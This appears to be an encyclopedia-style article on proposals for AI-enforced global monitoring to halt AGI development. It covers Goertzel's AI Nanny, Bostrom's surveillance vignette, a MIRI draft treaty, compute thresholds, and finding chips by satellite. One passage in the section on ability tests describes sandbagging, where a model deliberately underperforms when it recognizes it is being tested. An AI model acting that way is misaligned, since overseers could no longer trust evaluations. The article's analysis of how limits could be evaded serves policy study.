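# AI-enforced global monitoring to detect and stop AGI development

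## What a global AI monitor would do, and who has proposed one

A global AI monitor is a hypothetical AI system that would watch the world's AI chips, data centers and research for signs that someone is building artificial general intelligence (AGI) without permission, and would then report the project or stop it. Futurists and philosophers have sketched versions of it. Engineers and arms-control researchers have separately designed many of its parts, mostly for treaties that people would administer.

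For example, sales records might show a few thousand AI processors going to a company that never installed them at the address it gave. Some months later, a disused factory in another country starts to draw far more electricity than a building its size should need, and satellite images show new cooling units on the roof. An official who saw only one of these records would probably ignore it. The monitor matches the dates across all of them and estimates that the factory houses an illegal training run (the long computation that produces an AI model). A detection-only monitor would then pass the evidence to human officials, who decide what to do, while a monitor with autonomous enforcement would act without waiting for them, for instance by disabling the chips remotely.

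No such system exists in either form.

### Basic terms, and why some people want AGI stopped

AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions differ, which is a practical problem for anyone enforcing a ban. Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Many people who fear AGI fear it mainly as a step toward superintelligence, since an AI that could do AI research as well as its makers might quickly help build something smarter than itself.

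Compute is the computing power that developers use to make or run AI. It is measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. The size of a training run is given in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. Chips are commonly compared with the H100, an Nvidia AI processor that performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. One H100-equivalent is that much capacity, whatever chips supply it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that sixteen H100s cost around \$500,000 in 2025 and would need about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to perform $10^{24}$. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train, so the same sixteen chips would have needed about six years. Developers therefore use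 thousands of chips at once, and most proposals for monitoring AI development start with the chips.

The main argument for stopping AGI is that its developers may be unable to control it. Training a modern AI model adjusts billions of numerical weights, and developers can neither set a goal directly in those weights nor confidently predict how the system will act in a new situation. If such a system had the wrong goals and more ability than any human opponent, it might disempower or kill everyone, leaving no chance to correct the mistake. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task; the rest gave a lower chance. Other people would support a halt because they worry about engineered pathogens, mass unemployment or the power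 that a superintelligence would give its owner.

The argument for making the monitor global is that stopping AGI development in only some countries would gain limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pact between only those two countries might gain a couple of years. To get around this, some people have considered a pivotal act, a single action, usually imagined as done with a powerful AI, that ends the danger from unsafe AGI projects. Switching on a monitor that no project could evade would be one example.

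### The AI as guardian

In a 1966 book, D. F. Parkhill described a "computer utility" and noted that the American military was linking its widely scattered command systems into one network. He thought it conceivable that the American and Soviet networks might one day join under the United Nations to keep the peace and police arms-control agreements.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a monitor that would itself be an AGI, "somewhat above the human level" and perhaps as far above people as people are above apes. Goertzel eventually wanted a Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence begins to improve so fast that people can no longer predict or steer what follows, but he thought humanity needed time to work out what a good one would be. The AGI would keep order in the meantime. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems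 worldwide, online and in the physical world. It would control a very large number of robots and have links to robot factories, self-driving cars, and the automation systems in homes and other buildings. It would have an explicit list of goals and a procedure for choosing whichever actions it calculated would best serve them.

The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against changing its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would work to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would listen to thoughtful people who told it that it had misread its instructions. Within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary, it would hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI. The list of goals doesn't mention AGI, but the ban follows from a mandate to prevent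 any technology that would threaten the Nanny's ability to pursue its other goals, and a rival AGI is the obvious example.

Goertzel rests the case on five premises:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. Humans will become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and head off disasters.
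4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier thing to build than a technology that would, with predictably high probability, bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

He calls the first four empirical and likely, though uncertain, and the fifth a value judgment. The fifth is the reason for the 200-year limit. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever.

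The fourth premise has aged worst. Goertzel separated building an AGI from turning it into a Nanny, and he expected little trouble with the conversion if the AGI had explicitly written goals, as in OpenCog and the similar architectures he favored. He granted that the conversion might be much harder if the designers only weakly understood the system's inner workings, as is the case with the trained networks that now lead the field. His plan begins with a list of preprogrammed goals, and these networks have no obvious place to put them.

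He also answered several objections, some more successfully than others. He wrote that the plan would "sort of" require a world government, since either the strongest governments would have to cooperate more closely than they ever have, or one party would have to install the Nanny without asking anyone else. The second route is effectively a pivotal act. He had no perfect answer to how anyone could specify the goals precisely enough, and he conceded that the Nanny might misread even the instruction to stay open to correction. To explain how it would spot a project that was about to produce something smarter than itself, he compared it to a bright person supervising a room full of chimps. That comparison holds only if the monitor really is that far ahead of the people it watches. He made clear that he was describing a general class of systems and had not written a specification.

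*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, reaches surveillance through a different argument. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's leading example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Suppose that one person in a million would use it, even if they died doing so. Threats of punishment would not deter these people, and the materials would be everywhere, so the police would have to catch every one of them during the preparations.

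Bostrom illustrates what that would take with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI algorithms classify what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues. If something looks suspicious, the system relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Only the few who carry on after repeated warnings are arrested. Bostrom estimates that the cost could fall below 1% of world GDP, and he leaves discussion of the dangers almost entirely to other writers. He considers it an open question whether the urn holds a black ball, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident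 that it doesn't.

This vignette fits AGI poorly, though writers who want to stop AGI sometimes cite it. Bostrom designed the tags for lone individuals who could make weapons at home. He mentions artificial intelligence elsewhere in the paper, in a list of technologies that might give states a strong incentive to strike first. There he doubts that domestic surveillance would help much, because a government with perfect knowledge of its own citizens can still race against its neighbours. For that problem he prescribes global governance, with prohibitions and inspections as intrusive as necessary. Frontier AI development, which uses thousands of expensive chips, looks much more like the state problem. It would start to look like the problem of homemade weapons if a few people with ordinary computers could ever build AGI.

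### The treaty with automated parts

Scher and colleagues wrote a draft agreement in 2025 that centers on AI chips. The four lead authors work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from misaligned AI. Goertzel assumed that nobody can halt a technology, but Scher and colleagues think states could halt frontier AI for now, because it depends on scarce, specialized hardware that very few companies make.

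The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, and they could add other states to the Council. Every proactive decision would need consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a Director-General, and any Council member could veto the body's decisions. In an emergency, the Director-General could immediately tighten a limit for thirty days, and the change would then lapse unless the Council approved it.

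Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and gather the chips into declared facilities, which are data centers the authority knows about and can check. Owners could keep their property, and large data centers could stay where they are. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center.

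The draft would forbid training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP in those facilities. DeepSeek-V3's training took somewhat more than that. A run between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Limits on training alone would not hold for long. Scher and colleagues note that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year as algorithms improved. Their draft therefore also restricts research on stronger or more efficient general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips, but not on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Interviews with researchers, embedded auditors and protected whistleblowers would help show whether states were complying.

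A state that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the suspect state would have to open the site within 24 hours. If an attempt to build superintelligence were proven or imminent, members could move from sanctions to what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Any member could take such action on credible evidence, and the Council would review it. That is a surprising amount of discretion in a document otherwise built on consensus, but the authors argue that the rest of the draft can work only if the threat of force is credible.

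The agreement would have no expiry date. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but would have to give up its large chip clusters or make them inoperable. Conditions for lifting the restrictions might include years of demonstrated success by a research field in making AI systems safe.

Machines would do much of the monitoring. Scher and colleagues list tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and mechanisms on the chips, possibly including a remote off switch. This has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which collects data from more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors at nuclear facilities. The agency's sensors support its human inspectors, and the proposed ones would too. Scher and colleagues want people on site from the start, because owners could probably defeat the security of current chips. They believe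 the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, though this is untested, and they say the political will is missing. They also list drawbacks: lost benefits from better AI, the end of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information, and some new opportunities for authoritarian governments.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Under watch | Who judges | Who acts | Duration |
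|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Nanny (2011) | Everything online and in the physical world | The AI | The AI, through robots and connected machines | Up to 200 years |
| High-tech Panopticon (2019) | Every person's movements and speech | AI sorts, a human officer decides | Police, inspectors or drones that the officer sends | No end date |
| MIRI draft agreement (2025) | AI chips, large training runs, restricted research | Inspectors, a technical body and the US–China Council | Member states | Unlimited, until states agree that the danger has passed |

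Neither proposal explains in technical detail how the monitor would detect AGI development. Goertzel lists what the AI Nanny could observe and control, but gives no method for distinguishing a forbidden training run from a weather simulation. Bostrom's classifier would check video from cameras worn around people's necks for signs of someone assembling a bomb, but those cameras would miss most signs of an AGI project.

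The MIRI draft has numbers, deadlines and definitions, but it was written for inspectors and diplomats, and it never has an AI decide whether a violation has occurred. It would also outlaw the Nanny, because its first article bars every party from developing superintelligence by any means, and a system as far above humans as humans are above apes would surely qualify. The Technical Body could exempt activities it considered safe from the training limits, so a modest monitor might be allowed. Putting an AI in charge of the treaty would require changing the treaty's terms as well as adding software.

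### The state of play in late 2026

Governments are a long way from any of these designs. In July 2026, a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to pace AI development. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agenda is more modest than the name suggests, since the White House uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the talks to cover methods of testing models before release, human command of the technology, and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These topics do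 not include counting chips or inspecting data centers.

When Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should have no autonomy over major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). If that understanding holds, it rules out a monitor that could order an air strike by itself.

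A working monitor would need a rule that a machine can apply, and sensors to find the world's chips, check what they are computing and detect dangerous research that needs few chips. It would have to distinguish a real AGI project from many innocent ones, even when a capable state was trying hard to hide it. People or machines would then need the power to stop the project in time. The monitor's builders would also have to decide how intelligent to make it and how much freedom everyone else would lose under it.

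## Defining prohibited AGI development so that a machine can enforce it

A monitor whose only instruction was to stop people from building AGI would have nothing to check. AGI is an ability that a finished system either has or lacks, and the monitor must act before anyone finishes the system. Until then, it can observe only chips, electricity, computer code and the people who work with them.

A better definition of AGI would not make a ban enforceable by machine. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) points out that "human-level AI" leaves open which humans and which abilities. He prefers to define AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. People could reasonably debate whether a system has those properties, but a machine could not determine this from power meter readings. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully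 execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could test for this directly, because a positive result would mean humanity had been destroyed.

The draft gets around this problem by presuming that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they intended. Its drafters would have preferred to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before training it. The rule therefore limits training, which can be measured, and it works only as well as those measurements predict ability.

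### Total training compute

The usual stand-in is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. A developer can calculate it by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they run, or estimate it in advance from the design of the model and the amount of data. For example, one Nvidia A100, an older chip, performs $3.12\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second, or about $1.9\times10^{20}$ FLOP in a week.

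Heim and Koessler (2024) defend training compute as a measure in *Training Compute Thresholds*. For general-purpose models, more training compute has fairly reliably reduced error, and models with lower error have tended to be more capable. With a given algorithm, a developer can't cut compute without making the model worse, but could deliberately get a low benchmark score. Companies know how much compute they will use before they start because they have to budget for it, and a cloud provider can check the amount without seeing the code or the data. The measure also mostly spares small developers, since the final training run for a $10^{26}$ FLOP model cost about \$70 million in computing alone at an optimistic 2024 rental price.

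Training compute is a crude proxy for danger. It predicts a model's error, error predicts its ability, and ability predicts its risk, but each only loosely. Specialized AI tools for biology typically need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold set for general-purpose models would miss a dangerous one. The same threshold would also catch a very large training run for driving software, so Scher and colleagues would let their technical body exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

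Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold to be only a first filter. A developer that crosses it should have to notify the regulator and test the model more closely, and the results should then determine most of the safety measures. The European Union's AI Act works roughly like this. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model is an exception. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above $10^{26}$ FLOP.

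A ban is much more severe than a notification requirement. Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger requirements that are easy to meet and reverse, and that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Scher and colleagues instead propose banning training at a tenth of the compute level where the EU starts requiring risk assessments. I think they disagree mostly about how harmful a mistake would be.

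If a regulator wrongly flags a harmless model, a company has to do some paperwork. If one missed model could kill everyone, a rule that forbids many harmless models might still be worth having. The more likely that outcome is, the more harmless models it might be worth forbidding.

### The published limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), by Koopmanschap and Barten, compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements and found that four set numerical thresholds. The four are the proposals by Scher and colleagues and by Aguirre, a 2025 plan for a global "pause button" by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues. In the table, "post-training" means further training of an existing model.

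| Proposal | Training ban | Post-training ban | Cluster ban | Training needs a license or monitoring | Cluster needs a license or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ FLOP | none | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{23}$ FLOP | none | from $10^{22}$ FLOP | above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ FLOP | none | $10^{19}$ FLOP/s | from $10^{25}$ FLOP | from $10^{17}$ FLOP/s |
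| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ FLOP | none | $10^{20}$ FLOP/s | from $10^{25}$ FLOP | from $10^{18}$ FLOP/s |

The compute thresholds in the proposed training bans differ by a factor of a thousand. The lowest would forbid training runs as large as those that produced DeepSeek-R1 (about $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about $5\times10^{24}$), which anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above their threshold as of mid-2025. They set it low because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because they wanted a buffer against better algorithms. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an arms control precedent for limits below current levels, since it made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

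A ban at $10^{27}$ FLOP would be close to the largest runs of today, though developers publish few figures. Heim and Koessler put the leading models of mid-2024 between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP, with the compute in the largest runs growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, the leading runs of late 2026 would use between $2\times10^{26}$ and $2\times10^{27}$ FLOP. This rough extrapolation suggests that Miotti and Aguirre's limits would hold developers near their current scale, while those of Scher and colleagues would return them to the scale of several years ago.

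### How long a forbidden run takes

The time a run needs is its total FLOP divided by the speed of the cluster. At 16-bit precision an H100 performs $9.89\times10^{14}$ FLOP per second, so $N$ of them at full use need

$$t = \frac{\text{total FLOP}}{N \times 9.89\times10^{14}}\ \text{seconds}.$$

| H100s | $10^{22}$ FLOP | $10^{24}$ FLOP | $10^{27}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 2,000 years |
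| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 1.7 minutes | 2.8 hours | 117 days |

Real runs go more slowly because chips spend time waiting for data. However, an H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so an 8-bit run that uses half the chips' capacity takes about as long as the table shows. To keep developers from exploiting the choice of number format, Scher and colleagues' rule counts either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

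The middle column is a problem for any monitor that waits for a run's total compute to reach the limit. Someone with 10,000 H100s could start training on Saturday morning and pass the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit on Sunday, so an alarm set at the limit would go off when the run was already illegal. This is the main reason to limit cluster size as well, since a monitor can check it before any training starts. Under the cap that Miotti and colleagues propose, the largest legal cluster would be about as fast as 10,000 H100s and would need about three years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP.

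Owners would declare their clusters and inspectors would count the chips, which requires defining a cluster. Finding undeclared clusters is a separate problem. Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same task. The limit of 16 H100-equivalents applies to memory (1,280 gigabytes in total) as well as speed, to make it harder to split a run across many small sites.

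This definition covers every supercomputer, including those used only to simulate the weather. It could miss ordinary graphics cards spread across many homes and offices, since the law would treat them as a cluster only if someone noticed they were working together. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis, so their findings don't show how serious this gap is. Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

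### Later training

A finished model can improve with further training, for example through practice on problems with checkable answers. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main run can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. They still recommend leaving this work out of the compute count, because in 2024 it usually took around 1% of the compute of the main run, and because thousands of outside companies adapt the same models, so regulators would have to measure again each time. The first reason is weaker now because developers of reasoning models rely much more on later training.

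The EU counts compute from all of these stages together. Scher and colleagues need a separate limit for post-training because people already have copies of many models trained with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, and no treaty can recall them. Anything someone does to such a model after the treaty takes effect counts as post-training and is banned if it uses more than $10^{23}$ FLOP.

According to the table of running times, sixteen H100s, the most anyone could keep undeclared, would need two years to reach the training ban but only 73 days to reach the post-training ban. The cluster limit therefore enforces the post-training limit rather poorly. A developer could also evade the post-training limit by splitting the work into several runs, if the compute from successive runs on one model isn't added together. Miotti and colleagues set no numerical limit and instead require a license for modifications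 that increase a model's capability. That would leave harmless adaptations alone, but someone would have to judge whether a modification makes the model more capable, and the numerical limits were supposed to avoid that judgment.

### Tests of ability

Testing the model itself seems much more direct. Developers, regulators or outside specialists would run standard benchmarks on it or have experts probe it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines bans on systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large part of today's intellectual work, or carry out cyberattacks at a given level. But he notes that nobody has defined such abilities precisely enough to prevent deliberate evasion. States would also disagree about which abilities are too valuable to forbid.

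There is no model to test before training begins. Scher and colleagues would let their technical body request checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model, and pause the run if one looked worrying. Such tests can help stop an approved run, but not one that nobody declared, and they can detect AGI only after someone has built it.

A worse difficulty is that no test can prove that a model lacks an ability. When testers fail to get a model to write a working cyberattack, they learn only that their own prompts and tools didn't produce one. Small changes in wording can change a model's performance considerably, and somebody else may have better tools next year. Finke describes a related case, in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get a protected AI system to answer ten harmful questions. They often succeeded on individual questions, but nobody got answers to all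 ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The experiment tested a model's safeguards rather than its abilities, but the same caution applies to any claim that a search has been thorough enough.

Developers may also have reasons to want low scores, and they can choose the tests that suit them or train a model to do badly. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and they worry that a deceptive model might do it without anyone's instruction. Such a model would have to recognize when it was being tested, and artificial tasks often differ from real work in ways a capable system could notice. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model has an ability, provided it hasn't seen the answers before, but a low score is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

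Tests also flag harmless work. A model that is good at finding security holes would exceed a limit on hacking ability even if a company used it only to repair its own software.

### Types of research

Limits on compute don't stop developers from using it more efficiently, and Finke assumes that even a cap below current practice would not pause AI progress. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore adds research restrictions and a list of approved training methods.

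The list is one of the easier rules to automate, at least in part, since an AI could compare code with it and pass anything unfamiliar to a person. But it would hold up harmless new methods along with dangerous ones. A better way to train a medical model, for example, would have to wait for approval if the run was large enough. Below $10^{22}$ FLOP nobody would look at the code, so a researcher could develop a new method in small experiments, and detecting that would require monitoring researchers themselves. If someone found a route to AGI outside today's neural networks that needed few chips, the compute limits would do little to stop it.

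### Why a fixed number goes stale

Suppose that reaching some dangerous level of ability takes $C_0$ FLOP today, and that better algorithms divide the requirement by $r$ each year. After $t$ years it takes

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^{\,t}}.$$

Scher and colleagues use $r = 3$. A model that needs $10^{24}$ FLOP today would then need about $3.7\times10^{22}$ in three years and $10^{22}$, a level the draft allows without permission, in a little over four. If the limit stayed at $10^{24}$, a legal run at the limit three years from now would produce a model as good as one that takes $2.7\times10^{25}$ FLOP today.

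The cluster limit would have to fall at the same rate, from sixteen H100-equivalents to fewer than two after two years (roughly \$55,000 of chips at 2025 prices).

Nobody knows $r$ very well. The figure of three comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on language models, and Heim and Koessler count only a few papers on the subject. Researchers don't agree on which measure of performance to use, or whether to take it before or after post-training. With $r = 2$ the fall from $10^{24}$ to $10^{22}$ would take almost seven years, and with $r = 5$ it would take less than three. AI systems that do AI research could raise $r$, while a research ban should lower it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the size of the ban's effect to future work, although how long any treaty can last depends on it.

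An average also hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the required compute by a factor of 7.2, close to two years of ordinary progress. The treaty's administrators would have time to adjust to a steady decline, but a jump of that size might come without warning.

One response is to measure effective compute, which adjusts the raw number of operations for improvements in algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from a quarter of the operations, a run with that method counts four times as much. Heim and Koessler recommend against using it in regulation for now, because regulators would have to agree on a measure of performance and see details that companies keep secret.

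They also give reasons to raise a threshold over time. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, and society may get better at coping with them. Chip performance per dollar also doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold applies to more and more small companies. This is a sensible reason to raise a reporting threshold, but not the threshold for a ban, because cheaper chips also let more people break the ban.

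### Models that learn from models, and models that think for longer

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. The small model can gain much of the stronger model's ability without repeating its training, so its own FLOP count understates how capable it is. The EU's rules count the compute a developer spends generating synthetic data, which helps if the regulator knows where the data came from. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, officials could examine the training data of any run above $10^{22}$ FLOP, but they would still have to work out which texts a stronger model had written.

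Developers can also use compute while running a model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and a developer can run many copies at once and keep the best result. None of this changes the model's weights, so it doesn't count as training. Scher and colleagues explicitly leave prompting out of their list of controlled methods. They say that if an AI that could cause a catastrophe simply by running already existed, governments would have to control its use as well, which would require more invasive measures. This is one of their arguments for stopping early.

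Aguirre wants hard caps on the compute used for both training and running AI. A cap on operations per second is simple, but a data center that answers millions of short questions may perform as many as one that runs a thousand copies of a model on a single secret project. The monitor could distinguish them only with information about what the chips were computing.

### Who may change the rule

The right limit changes, so someone must be able to adjust it quickly. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligence, would let the head of the agency change a limit for thirty days, as would the draft by Scher and colleagues. Under the *Tentative Draft*, a council of fifteen countries would then have 24 hours to reach consensus, after which a majority vote would decide. Scher and colleagues instead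 give the United States and China a veto.

The veto makes it easier for both countries to join. But when they disagree, the threshold reverts to its old value instead of falling, and an old value becomes more permissive every year. A majority vote would avoid that deadlock, but the two leading AI powers would have to accept limits that other countries had passed over their objections, which neither seems likely to do at the moment.

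For raising the limit, Finke suggests an agreement that runs for five years while a new organization works out the conditions for relaxing it. The member states would then accept those conditions, extend the agreement by two years or end it. He expects companies with money at stake to try to meet the conditions on paper whether or not AI has become safer, while opponents of AI might provoke incidents to keep the limits in place. None of these proposals lets a machine set the limit, which would give it the power to make the law as well as enforce it.

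Finke also describes a tension between accuracy and verifiability. "Resume when AI is safe" expresses what people want, but nobody can check it unambiguously, while "resume in five years" is easy to check but doesn't depend on whether AI is safe. He puts accuracy first because he is writing for governments, which can argue about evidence. For a machine that has to act on a rule, verifiability should probably come first.

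The ban itself involves the same choice between a measurable limit and a broad standard. Given honest records, anyone can check whether a training run exceeded $10^{24}$ FLOP, but a developer can avoid the limit by planning a run of $9.9\times10^{23}$. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, accepted a similar weakness in exchange for fewer disputes over wording. The first article of the draft by Scher and colleagues instead forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence. That phrase covers distillation, clever use of running compute and methods that nobody has invented yet. But if a machine had to apply it, the machine's interpretation of "materially" would become the law, and a developer could not know in advance whether a project was legal.

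In a workable compromise, the monitor would flag any run or cluster above a numerical limit and any unlisted method, and human officials would apply the vague standard to cases that the limits miss. As in the EU, a developer could try to rebut the presumption. The rebuttal should rest on what the system is built to do, such as driving, because a general-purpose model that shows no dangerous capabilities in tests may still have some that nobody thought to test for.

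## Finding the world's AI chips and data centers

A verification authority can enforce limits on training runs or clusters only for the chips it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore argue that if anyone holds enough chips to break an agreement, the authority must control those chips. To do this, it has to keep monitored chips from running forbidden jobs, make sure that newly made chips go into monitored facilities, and find existing chips that nobody declared.

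They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits get stricter. The other tasks concern chips that the authority already knows exist, and each has a crude fallback. If inspectors can't tell what a declared data center is computing, they can cut its power. If officials lose track of new chips, they can stop production at the handful of factories that make them. There is no comparable fallback for a data center that nobody suspects. Under a stricter limit, smaller clusters also become dangerous, and these give off less heat, use less electricity and leave fewer records.

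In principle the authority would have to search only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips could reach a hidden facility afterwards. But AI chips last for several years, and any that the search missed would become more dangerous as improved algorithms let them train better models.

### What satellites can see

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which has to be removed from the building. An H100 with its share of the server draws about a kilowatt, so 10,000 of them give off about 10 megawatts (MW). At that scale, operators use large water-cooled chillers or rows of cooling towers, which are fan-driven units that shed heat by evaporating water. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with that many chips would fit into about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. Buildings that small rarely need cooling towers. In the United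 States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have one, compared with 3% of smaller buildings. That 3% is still a lot of buildings, so an analyst would also have to consider the size and layout of the towers.

Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which draws about 1 MW, would more likely use air-cooled chillers. These are long boxes with fans, and they are also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-meter container, and their outdoor cooling units look like the packaged air conditioners on 43% of American commercial buildings.

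The table also lists chip costs, at the 2025 price of roughly \$31,000 per H100, and how long each cluster would take at full use to reach the threshold for the training ban in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

| Cluster | Power | Cooling visible from above | Electricity customers that look similar | Price of the chips | Time to $10^{24}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency mines | \$310 million | 28 hours |
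| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses | \$31 million | 12 days |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of mid-size businesses | \$3 million | 117 days |

How much the fading signal matters depends on the limit being enforced. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach the $10^{27}$ FLOP at which Aguirre and Miotti would ban training, which leaves plenty of time to find it. But Scher and colleagues would forbid more than sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities, and that cap is about 1/600 of the size that satellites detect reliably.

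The evidence for that detection limit is thin. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies buildings in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below it (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They don't state how many larger sites the sample contained, or how often the program mistook ordinary buildings for data centers. A program that recognizes half of all small data centers would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real cutoff could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

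Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research organization finds and measures large data centers for a public database. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup diesel generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data center from a warehouse or factory. They then use the number and diameter of the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each implied 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Further analysis suggested that about 80% of power estimates would be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. However, Epoch AI once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because its analysts had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

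Even a large AI data center can be hard to spot in satellite images. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, operators usually put water-cooled chillers indoors, and the small fans on air-cooled chillers show up clearly only in images sharper than 30 centimeters per pixel. In hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, the substation may be indoors too.

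Commercial satellite images cost from about \$15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Covering all of China once at the lowest price would cost around \$144 million. A government could afford that, but it would need software to search the images.

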